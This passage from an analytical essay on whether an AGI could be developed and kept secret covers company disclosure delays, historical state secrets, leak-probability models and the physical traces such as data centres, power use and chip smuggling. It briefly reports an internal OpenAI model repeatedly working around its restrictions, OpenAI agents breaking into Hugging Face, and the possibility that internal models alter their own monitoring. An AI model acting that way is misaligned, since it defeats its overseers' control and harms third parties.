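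Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review, its first of that kind, before opening an early version to widespread internal use on 24 February. The public found out 30 days later because of a mistake. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files were in a searchable public store because Anthropic's publishing software made uploads public unless somebody changed a setting. One was a draft announcement that described Mythos as the most powerful model the company had ever developed.

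The draft had headings and a publication date, so Anthropic clearly meant to announce the model at some point. It published the system card on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. If it had originally planned to publish then, the leak shortened the disclosure gap by only 12 days. Even 42 days is well below Kokotajlo's three months.

During those weeks, the post's claim that companies rarely hold much better models than those they have released did not hold for Anthropic. The system card calls the improvement over Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, "a striking leap". Anthropic's staff used the new model widely and some customers were testing it by the time of the leak, so it was not confined to a small, isolated group.

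Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive security work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In June it released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners (Anthropic, 2026). Counting from the first internal use of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5, the public waited about three and a half months for a model of the same class.

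OpenAI's mathematics models became public in a different way, because the company wanted to publicize their results. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei's announcement that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's olympiad problems, under the same time limits as human contestants and without tools or internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reports that only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold. The problems were new that year, so the result cannot have been secret for long, but OpenAI did not say how long it had the model before the announcement.

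OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company planned no release at that level of mathematical ability for "many months", although GPT-5 was coming soon. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, inferred that GPT-5 might be well behind what OpenAI had internally. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek thought a release was possible by the end of 2025. He later promised a "much better version" in the coming months, The Decoder reported. If OpenAI releases only an improved version, the public will never get the original, and its release gap will have no end date.

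The public can know about a system and still miss important facts about it. Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. On 20 July, it first explained that staff had been using this long-horizon model, which was built to work alone for very long periods, that the model had repeatedly worked around its restrictions, and that the company had paused access and later restored it.

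On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest risk level for cybersecurity. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company released the model to a limited set of organisations two days later. The date the model first worked is less clear. *GPT 6*, an independent page that tracks the model, estimates that the main stage of training ended around July. If that is roughly right, a matter of weeks passed between the model first working and the August disclosure.

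GPT-4 therefore falls within Kokotajlo's range, and Mythos Preview falls below it. The other three cases can't be used to test his guess because their starting dates are missing. The two models with the most dangerous cyber abilities also complicate his account of motives. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted who could use these models because of the danger, but both published a good deal about them. Fear of misuse lengthened the release gap but did not obviously lengthen the disclosure gap.

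Neither essay's prediction has been fully tested, though, because both concern AI that can take over AI research. Anthropic judged in April that Mythos Preview did not meet its threshold for this, which is compressing two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in that conclusion than for any earlier model. A company whose system did meet the threshold would have a much stronger reason to keep quiet about it than Anthropic had in February.

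### What outsiders can know about internal use

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They looked for public evidence of how companies do this and found little. They quote the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, which states that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

Stix and colleagues found their cases in scattered sources. OpenAI had finished Voice Engine, a model that imitates voices, in late 2022, and they put its public appearance in early 2024, more than a year later. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. Meta's researchers published a paper about TestGen-LLM, a tool for writing software tests that Meta used only on its own platforms. Stix and colleagues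 also say GPT-4 was available internally for six months. That figure probably comes from OpenAI's statement that it spent six months making the model safer, but the training date in the system card suggests a slightly longer period.

This evidence is uneven. Voice Engine is a narrow tool, so its long gap is a poor guide to how long a company would keep back a general system it could sell to almost anyone. The claim about Anthropic's 2022 model rests on one employee's word, and outsiders could not compare the two models at the time.

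Outsiders usually learn what a model can do when a company releases it or shortly afterwards. Executives also volunteer some facts about internal use, such as Google's statement in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. But outsiders generally cannot tell which unreleased models a company is using, who has access to them, whether anybody tested them first or what safeguards they have. Companies experiment with, but do not release, "helpful-only" versions that obey every request, including harmful ones. There is also no public evidence about whether internal models can change the company's code, use its data centres freely or alter the systems meant to monitor them.

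Stix and colleagues say that there is no evidence either way. A company may test its internal models thoroughly and restrict them tightly without outsiders seeing any of this. The lack of information is therefore a poor reason to believe that some company has a secret AGI, but a good reason not to assume that public models are the most capable that exist.

Since 2025, companies have become more open about some of their internal use of models. Anthropic gave the exact date on which staff started using Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE reported that Astra was powering agents inside OpenAI before its release, and OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation, a check for unwanted behaviour, that can now block a model from internal use. These details help outsiders reconstruct the history of a model they have heard of, but don't reveal one that its developer has never mentioned, which is why Kokotajlo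 wants companies to publish their best internal test scores.

### The secrets missing from the table

Outsiders can measure a release gap while it lasts. After OpenAI announced its olympiad model in July 2025, for example, anyone could count the months it remained unreleased. But outsiders can measure a disclosure gap only after it ends, and only if the company says when it began.

The known gaps between finishing a system and announcing it are shorter, on average, than the full set of gaps, because outsiders can measure a gap only after it ends. If ten companies each finish an important system on 1 January, five might announce theirs after two months and five after two years. At the end of the first year, an observer who collects all the known cases will find five gaps of two months each, although the average for all ten companies is 13 months.

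Some systems may never be counted because the public never learns of them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that a model OpenAI had never released or publicly named played a key role, and that the company has since deactivated it. The public heard of this model because of the attack. If the model had not taken part in an attack and OpenAI had later replaced it with a better one, the company might have had no reason to mention it.

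Two other biases make delays look longer than they are. People remember long delays such as GPT-4's and are less likely to write about a model that a company announced a week after finishing it. Counting from the end of training also exaggerates the delay when the early version was much worse than the released one. For ordinary products, these biases may partly offset the ones that make delays look shorter. They offer little reassurance about a company that is trying to hide a system, because that system would not be in the data.

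The choice of cases has a large effect on s, the concealment probability. In the earlier example, a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving over four years, spread evenly. A one-month gap like Mythos Preview's then makes s about 2%, GPT-4's seven months make it about 15%, and a gap of 15 months, roughly Voice Engine's, makes it 31%. A forecaster who used only the two measured gaps in the table would therefore put s between 2% and 15%, and should then add something for secrets that have not come out, though the dated cases cannot show how much.

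## Could a military or intelligence project get there first and stay secret?

All the delays measured so far come from companies that sell AI. A military or intelligence agency has no customers or investors waiting for a product, and its staff can go to prison for revealing secrets. Governments have hidden large and important projects, but how long the secrets lasted, and from whom they were kept, has varied widely.

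### Who knew about earlier state secrets

The United States hid the Manhattan Project, its effort to build an atomic bomb, from the public for about three years, until it bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. Most of Congress did not know either, though the War Department told a handful of congressional leaders in 1944, who helped pass the funding without explaining it to their colleagues. Harry Truman had asked questions about one of the project's plants as a senator, but he received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

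The Soviet government knew much more than Congress did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave it details of the bomb's design. In 1942, before the laboratory opened, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission and that the field's leading researchers seemed to have stopped publishing. He guessed that their work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

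Some experts without secret information were badly wrong. Werner Heisenberg, a leader of Germany's nuclear research, at first refused to believe the news that an atomic bomb had been dropped on Hiroshima. American intelligence later made a similar mistake about the Soviet Union. On 20 September 1949, a CIA memorandum gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union had tested one on 29 August. American aircraft had already collected fallout from the test, though the news had evidently not reached the people who wrote the memorandum. A reader without secret information could not have known the forecast was wrong until Truman announced the test on 23 September.

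Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for more than 25 years. The technique lets two people exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key, and it now protects most internet traffic. James Ellis of GCHQ worked out by 1970 that it was possible, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson had found practical methods by 1974. GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), but did not tell the public until December 1997.

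By then, academics in the United States had independently discovered the same methods and published them, starting in 1976. The public therefore lacked the capability for about six years, but took 27 years to learn who had found it first. Someone who predicted in 1970 that public-key cryptography would exist by the end of 1975 would have been right, but would have looked wrong for 22 years.

China's new missile silos stayed hidden for a much shorter time. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how Hans Kristensen, Korda's colleague at the Federation of American Scientists, used a short video from Chinese state media to locate a missile training area where silos stood under inflatable domes, like those that cover tennis courts. The domes kept out the desert weather and hid the construction from satellites, but they were easy to recognise. Within a month in 2021, Korda and other researchers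 had used them to find three more fields, with room for 320 silos, more than twice as many as Russia operates. Work on the earliest of these fields seems to have begun in 2020, so the public probably missed it for about a year. Anyone who forecast during that year that China would keep its nuclear force small, as it had for decades, was relying on outdated information.

The US government probably knew sooner. Political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg write in Good Authority that the military's Strategic Command all but confirmed the discovery within days. They think the government may have kept quiet until then to protect its sources, or to avoid pressure at home for a confrontation with China. They also report speculation that China wanted people to find the silos, as part of a "shell game" to hide how many missiles it had. If so, the case is weaker evidence of how quickly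 outsiders find something that a state badly wants to hide.

Outsiders may still be able to make accurate estimates about a secret programme if everybody knows it exists. In 2010 Kristensen and Robert S. Norris used public documents to estimate that the United States had 5,100 nuclear warheads. As they were about to publish, the government declassified the number, which was 5,113. But Kristensen and Norris knew that the warheads existed and had decades of records to work from, while a forecaster trying to date the arrival of a hidden AGI would have neither advantage.

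In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine. These machines print the finest features on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. According to Reuters, the team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names, and it finished the prototype in early 2025. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive had said that China would need many years to develop the technology. He could still be right, because the prototype could generate the required light but had not made a working chip. As with GPT-4, the length of the delay before the public found out depends on what counts as having the capability.

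Rival or allied governments often learned these secrets before the public did, and they had their own reasons to stay silent. The same could easily happen with AGI. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). China might therefore find out about an undisclosed American AGI well before American voters do. This would not help anyone judge a forecast unless the Chinese government announced what it knew.

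### Why ideas stay hidden longer than factories

GCHQ's secret lasted about nine times as long as the Manhattan Project, but it came from a far smaller project. Ellis's idea fitted into a short paper, GCHQ could develop it without a factory or unusual supplies, and only a few people had to know about it. The bomb required whole new towns for the people who made its plutonium and enriched uranium. The projects' purposes also mattered, because using the bomb ended its secrecy, while GCHQ could have kept its mathematics secret indefinitely. GCHQ's staff also had little moral reason to leak the work.

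Outsiders can independently discover what a secret project has found. GCHQ could stop its own mathematicians from publishing their work on public-key cryptography, but it couldn't stop Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford from reaching the same idea within a few years. A state that discovered a better way to train AI would face the same risk, and probably a greater one, since many more people now work on AI than worked on cryptography outside government in the early 1970s.

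An AGI project would probably need both an idea, such as a new training method, and data centres to turn it into a working system. A small team could perhaps hide the method for years, since it might fit on a few pages. Data centres are harder to hide because they require chips, electricity and builders. An intelligence agency therefore has its best chance of hiding an AGI if AGI turns out to need much less compute than companies now use. If it needs as much compute as the largest companies have, or more, the project would look more like the Manhattan Project, and satellite images and chip sales might reveal it.

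### How the number of people affects a leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this relationship. He wanted to show that conspiracies large enough to fake the moon landings, for example, would soon fall apart. His model assumes that everyone who shares a secret wants to keep it, but that each person has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, whether on purpose or by accident. (This p has nothing to do with the earlier p, the probability that an AGI exists.) If N people share the secret, the chance that at least one of them leaks it in a year is:

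φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that the secret has come out after t years is then:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

Grimes estimated p from three scandals. The first was PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme, which the computer specialist Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The third was unreliable forensic science at the FBI. For each scandal, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, then solved the formula for p.

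| Scandal | People (N) | Years until exposure (t) | Leak rate per person per year (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

These rates follow from his inputs. The lowest, from PRISM, is about four leaks a year per million people who share a secret, and the FBI rate is about 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest rate for his main results to be as generous as possible to the conspirators. Even at that rate, he found that at most 2,521 people could share a secret for five years with less than a 5% chance of exposure.

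Suppose 1,000 people work on a secret AGI for two years. At the lowest rate, φ is 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^1000, or about 0.0041. Multiplying by two years gives 0.0082, so the chance of exposure, L, is 1 − e^(−0.0082), or 0.8%. At the FBI rate, it is 35%. The next table gives the results for projects of other sizes.

| People who share the secret | Exposed within two years, lowest rate | Exposed within two years, FBI rate |
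|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 7.7% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 49% | 86% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are nearly the same because the formula caps the chance of exposure within one year at 63%, however many people know. The cap arises because φ is a probability and can't be more than 1. It hardly affects small groups, but it makes secrets known to very many people look safer than they should.

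Three days after the original paper appeared, a reader pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) that its formula works only if the group stays the same size. The paper had also applied the formula to groups that shrink as their members die, and wrongly found that the chance of exposure eventually falls, even though an exposed secret cannot become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this by adding up the changing yearly rates instead of multiplying a single rate by the number of years, so the chance of exposure can only rise over time. The results for groups of constant size, including the ones above, did not change. The correction is useful for AI because a successful project would probably grow. If the AGI project had 500 people in its first year and 1,500 in its second, its chance of exposure at the lowest rate would again be 0.8%.

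The leak rate is a bigger problem than the formula. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three scandals came out. Nobody can list the secrets that have been kept, so nobody knows what share of secrets get out. Grimes had acknowledged that this might make his leak rates too high, but he thought his other assumptions were cautious enough to compensate. He added that even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly, but Watergate is also known only because it was exposed, so it doesn't help his case. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the corrected formula to claims about the pandemic but reused the earlier paper's leak rate, so it offers no new evidence on this point.

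Hagen also criticises how Grimes counted people. The 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. Grimes deliberately chose the high number because it lowers the estimated leak rate, but that rate describes a typical NSA employee and may be far too low for someone who knows the secret. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, their leak rate would have been 100 times higher. At that rate, 1,000 people who all knew about a secret AGI would have a 49% chance of exposing it within two years, not 0.8%. Counting only failed secrets makes the estimated rate too high, while counting uninvolved staff makes it too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

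A leak also doesn't always inform the public. At the lowest rate, the Manhattan Project, with 125,000 people over three years, would have had a 70% chance of exposure. Its secrets did leak to Moscow, but American newspapers did not report the bomb until the government announced it. Hagen points out that the public often ignores or disbelieves confessions and rumours. He also cites the philosopher David Coady's argument that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed. Temporary secrecy would also be enough for an AGI that has to stay hidden only until a forecast's deadline has passed.

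I would not use Grimes's model to set s, the concealment probability, because reasonable inputs give very different answers. The model is more useful for comparing projects. At either of his rates, a group of 100 is at least seven times less likely to be exposed within two years than a group of 1,000. So if AI systems take over much of the research, as predicted in the essay on secret intelligence explosions, a state could keep an AGI secret more easily than the atomic bomb.

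### How large a national AGI project could be

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, publicly urged it to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence capability". This was its top recommendation. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, which is a demanding standard.

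A programme that began with a public vote could still hide its progress, even though its existence would be known. After 1945, American intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union would try to build an atomic bomb, but still got the date wrong by about four years. A forecaster who knew that a national AGI project existed would have the same problem unless the government announced its results.

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much compute such a project could gather. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private companies' chips, and spend about as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak. They found that the project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times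 the compute used for GPT-4 and about 500 times that used for the largest model known when they wrote.

They reached this figure in two ways. At its peak, Apollo cost 0.8% of US national income, equivalent to about $244 billion a year today. Three years of spending at that level, with computing power getting steadily cheaper, would pay for a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. They also projected Nvidia's sales and the American share of them, which gave about 27 million H100-equivalents. Running all of these for 100 days would give about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

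The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think a determined government could find that much power, because companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027. They don't assume any particular level of secrecy, and they say they are not predicting such a project. They also say that developers usually have to run many smaller experiments before a very large training run, and that spending more money can't speed this up much.

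A project of this size would be hard to keep secret. It would use most of the AI chips that American companies are expected to have, so those companies' customers would notice that the chips were missing. An agency could more easily hide a project with 1% of the resources, which would have 270,000 H100-equivalents and need 74 megawatts. That would be enough for a training run about five times as large as the largest known in mid-2025, but far smaller than what private companies might be running by the end of 2027. To reach AGI first, the agency would need a considerably better method than those companies had.

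### Spy agencies that lack chips

In May 2026 the New York Times reported on a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for American spy agencies (reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*). Current and former officials said that the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not properly test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because they did not have enough of the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips these versions needed. The agencies had set aside too little money in earlier years to build suitable data centres.

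To get around the shortage, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, let the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos, which can run on older chips. She did so even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain threat after a dispute over how the military could use its models. The agencies were unlikely to catch up quickly because they mostly run classified AI in separate, specially protected data centres operated by Amazon Web Services, and new ones would take a long time to build even with immediate funding.

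This counts strongly against the idea that these agencies already had a better AI. An agency that secretly had an AGI would have little reason to struggle to run ChatGPT, or to rely on a company that the Pentagon distrusts. The $9 billion is also small beside a national project. At the chip prices Berg and Ho used, it would buy about 200,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of their 27 million, even if the agencies spent nothing on buildings or power.

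The Times report relies on unnamed officials. A White House spokesman complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but did not deny the shortage. Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets* says The Information, a technology news site, also had the story. It seems unlikely that the government invented the shortage to hide a secret lead, because the request was embarrassing and the Times had to learn of it from officials. The coverage also shows how hard it can be to keep even a classified purchase of this size out of the news.

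The evidence from May 2026 doesn't rule out a secret project. The officials may not have known about every programme, since most of the Manhattan Project's staff, and even a future president, did not know its purpose. A separate programme, perhaps at a different agency, could have its own chips. The shortage will also ease once the agencies have spent the money, so the evidence will become less useful each year. It also doesn't cover other countries.

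When the story appeared, Congress had not approved the $9 billion, although the administration was moving $800 million from other budgets to buy computing sooner. No later vote on the request seems to have been reported, but Congress approves much intelligence spending in classified documents and might never announce its decision.

Since then the NSA has continued to look to companies for its best AI. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency was negotiating with developers for "access to all the models" on the market (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*, 2026). An executive order in June had set up a voluntary process through which companies can give the government models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. Kosiba did not say whether anyone had used it. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026)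 reports that he also would not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme.

These arrangements suggest a more likely way for the US government to have a secret AGI. A company could build one and show it to the government before telling anyone else. Kokotajlo expects a company to tell the White House and hide the system from the public. The government might then ask the company to stay quiet for longer for national security reasons. This would make forecasts just as hard to check as an AGI built by the NSA would.

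### China and Beijing Military City

The American chip shortage is not evidence about China, whose government has shown a clear interest in AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that AGI has become an important goal of the state's technology planning. *PLA Daily Translation* (2026) discusses a full-page article on AGI and warfare that the Chinese military's newspaper published in January 2025. The article shows that military writers take AGI seriously, but an open newspaper discussion is poor evidence of a secret programme.

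China's military also has access to civilian work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines how it draws on AI from outside the armed forces. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres, at least 88 of which had documented ties to the military, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. Strider sells intelligence about such risks, so it has some incentive to find them. A tie to a sanctioned company is also only weak evidence of a role in a secret AGI project.

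The same report found plans for more than 750 exaflops of compute in China. If this refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI development, it equals roughly 750,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3% of what Berg and Ho thought an American national project could gather by the end of 2027. The two estimates cover different dates, and Strider could count only the projects it had found. Still, a secret Chinese project starting from this base would struggle to win through compute alone. As in the American case, it would need a better method, or one stolen by its spies.

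The most specific suggestion about a hidden Chinese project concerns a military site in southwest Beijing. AsiaNews (2025) reported, based on satellite images obtained by the Financial Times, that construction had begun in mid-2024 on a command centre, sometimes called Beijing Military City, that would be at least ten times the size of the Pentagon. Military experts thought the deep holes in the images were for bunkers to protect China's military leaders in a war, including a nuclear one.

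In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council giving his personal opinion, speculates that Beijing Military City could also hide a data centre for training AGI. He points out that the site covers about 1,500 acres and has room to expand. A command centre there would explain the tight security, and a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly hide their heat. He also argues that the builders of an AGI would prefer one huge site, because exchanging data takes longer when chips are far apart.

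All this shows only that the site would be suitable. People should expect guards, bunkers and deep holes at a military command centre whether or not it contains a data centre, so seeing them should hardly change anyone's estimate. Webster says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, although he describes his search as preliminary and says he is not a specialist. He adds that a government with a covert AGI programme would try to hide the evidence. That is reasonable, but it can't count in favour of his suggestion. If it did, he would be treating a lack of evidence as support, as Carla did when she blamed secrecy after her forecast seemed to fail.

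### Allowing for state projects in a forecast

A forecaster can allow for a state project by estimating s separately for companies and states, then weighting each estimate by the chance that that kind of developer builds the first AGI. Suppose Carla thinks that, if an AGI exists by the end of 2029, there is a 5% chance that a state project built it first. She also thinks a state's AGI would have a 60% chance of still being secret then, compared with 10% for a company's. Her overall s is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 12.5%. If she raises the chance that a state was first from 5% to 20%, s rises to 20%.

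These numbers are invented, but they show that a state's skill at keeping secrets has little effect on a forecast if the state is unlikely to build AGI first. The chip shortage is a good reason to give American spy agencies a low share for the next year or two. Carla has much less evidence about China, and she should raise the American share if Congress funds the programme the Commission wanted.

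## What traces would a hidden project leave, and how likely is it to be found?

Carla based her estimate of s on guesses about how well states and companies could hide an AGI. She could improve those guesses by asking what traces a hidden project would leave. It would need buildings, electricity, chips, money and staff, and outsiders supply or can see most of these. Some outsiders publish what they find, but chip sellers and foreign spies usually do not.

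### Buildings and cooling

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. To remove it, a large data centre needs rows of cooling machines, many of them outdoors or on the roof, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes how the research group uses satellite images to estimate the size of big AI data centres for a public database.

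Epoch's analysts measure the chillers and cooling towers in a high-resolution image, which shows how much power the whole site could use. They compare the result with permits and company statements. A site's total power is typically about 1.3 times the capacity of its computing equipment, because cooling and other overheads take the rest. The analysts then use the chip type and trends in chip efficiency to estimate the site's compute in H100-equivalents.

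Suppose the cooling equipment at a site could support 1,300 megawatts. Dividing by 1.3 gives 1,000 megawatts for the servers. If the chips need a kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, the site can hold about a million H100-equivalents. If they are twice as efficient, it can hold two million. Epoch says it can estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". That is more plausible for a site's power than for its compute, because images of the site don't show which chips are inside.

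When Epoch's database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States. They held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch estimated was about 15% of the compute that customers worldwide had received. Epoch had started with the largest American sites and planned to add other countries, so the other 85% was not necessarily secret. But the database could not yet have helped anyone find a Chinese project.

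The pictures also give some warning, because Epoch's sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. An observer who sees builders clearing the ground in early 2027 can reasonably assume that nobody will run a gigawatt of chips there before 2028.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise a data centre. The main halls are usually the largest buildings in the area and have flat, pale roofs. If a building of that size has only trucks and loading areas around it, it is probably a warehouse. Backup generators appear as thin rectangles in regular rows beside the halls, and cooling towers have round fans several feet across. Analysts can see these features if each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per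 square kilometre, so journalists and small research groups can afford them.

This gives people a better way to examine sites such as Beijing Military City, which Webster searched only as a non-specialist. A specialist would check whether the site has more cooling equipment, generators and electrical substations than a command centre should need.

The study mostly concerns sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller sites may be in existing buildings or in cities, where the signs are less clear. The agency project imagined earlier, with 1% of the resources of a national one, would need 74 megawatts for its chips, which is close to the size below which this method stops being reliable.

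According to the study, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images, even of large sites, reveal little about the number of chips, their type or how much power they use. The study still presents the images as an independent check on construction and a basis for broad estimates of capacity, though not as a way to see chips. In both of its cases, a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the study found differences between company announcements and what was happening at the site. But both companies had announced their sites, so the analyst knew where to look. Searching a whole country for an unannounced site is much harder.

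### Electricity

A one-gigawatt site draws about as much power as a million American homes. Its utility will know years in advance, because it has to plan for the extra load. Officials who approve new power lines will know too, and so may the neighbours. If the site has its own gas turbines, their round exhaust stacks show up in satellite images. An off-site power station is harder to identify as the data centre's supply.

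High electricity use also has innocent explanations. An aluminium smelter can use hundreds of megawatts, and so can a data centre that stores photographs and runs websites. Even inspectors with a site's power readings would struggle to tell whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to classify a data centre's work from its power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to mislead inspectors.

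### Chip sales and spending

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow the chips from the factory. A hidden data centre may be difficult to find, and a project might not need a single enormous one, because several smaller sites can increasingly work together on one training run.

Records can reveal a gap between the chips a company bought and those it can account for. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) treats the missing 50,000 as possible evidence of smuggling to China, but allows that none of them may have gone there.

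Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. Epoch reached it in two ways. It added up the known allegations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and allowed for undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might handle.

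The first method depends heavily on how much smuggling investigators notice. If they notice 80%, the 300,000 in the allegations imply a total of 375,000, but if they notice 10%, the total is 3 million. (Both totals assume every allegation is true. Epoch discounts the 300,000 because some may be false.) Epoch's central guess is that investigators notice 25%, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. This is reasonable, but chip smugglers may be better or worse at hiding than tax evaders.

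Other investigators have reported smaller quantities in more detail. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. So outsiders can sometimes find very small purchases, but only if the buyer or shipper left a record.

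Officials may know about a shipment before the public does. American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. According to Epoch, the Commerce Department had put shipments to the front company on hold long before the indictment made the allegations public.

The smuggling figures do not show that China has a secret AGI project. Smugglers sold the chips to many buyers, and one seller told reporters that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 at a time. The figures also leave out chips that China makes itself and chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which American rules generally allow. They would not help detect an American project, which could buy its chips legally. Nvidia would probably know that somebody had placed a very large order, but the public might not.

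The spending would also leave traces. Epoch puts the typical cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A site with 100 megawatts for its servers would therefore cost about $4.4 billion. Budget officials, bankers or investors would have to know about the spending, but they might not know what it was for. Newspapers reported the $9 billion request for the American spy agencies' chips. But a company that already spends tens of billions a year on data centres could pay for a secret project without making its total budget look unusual.

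### Recruitment, publications and leaks

Flyorov guessed that the United States had a bomb project because its physicists had stopped publishing. This method would work less well for AI because companies already keep many of their best techniques unpublished for commercial reasons, and a researcher who stops publishing may have taken a job at one of them. It would be more informative if several leading researchers left well-paid jobs at about the same time and nobody could say where they had gone.

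The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI, though estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring, monitor communications or question people close to the researchers. These methods will become less useful if AI systems take over the research.

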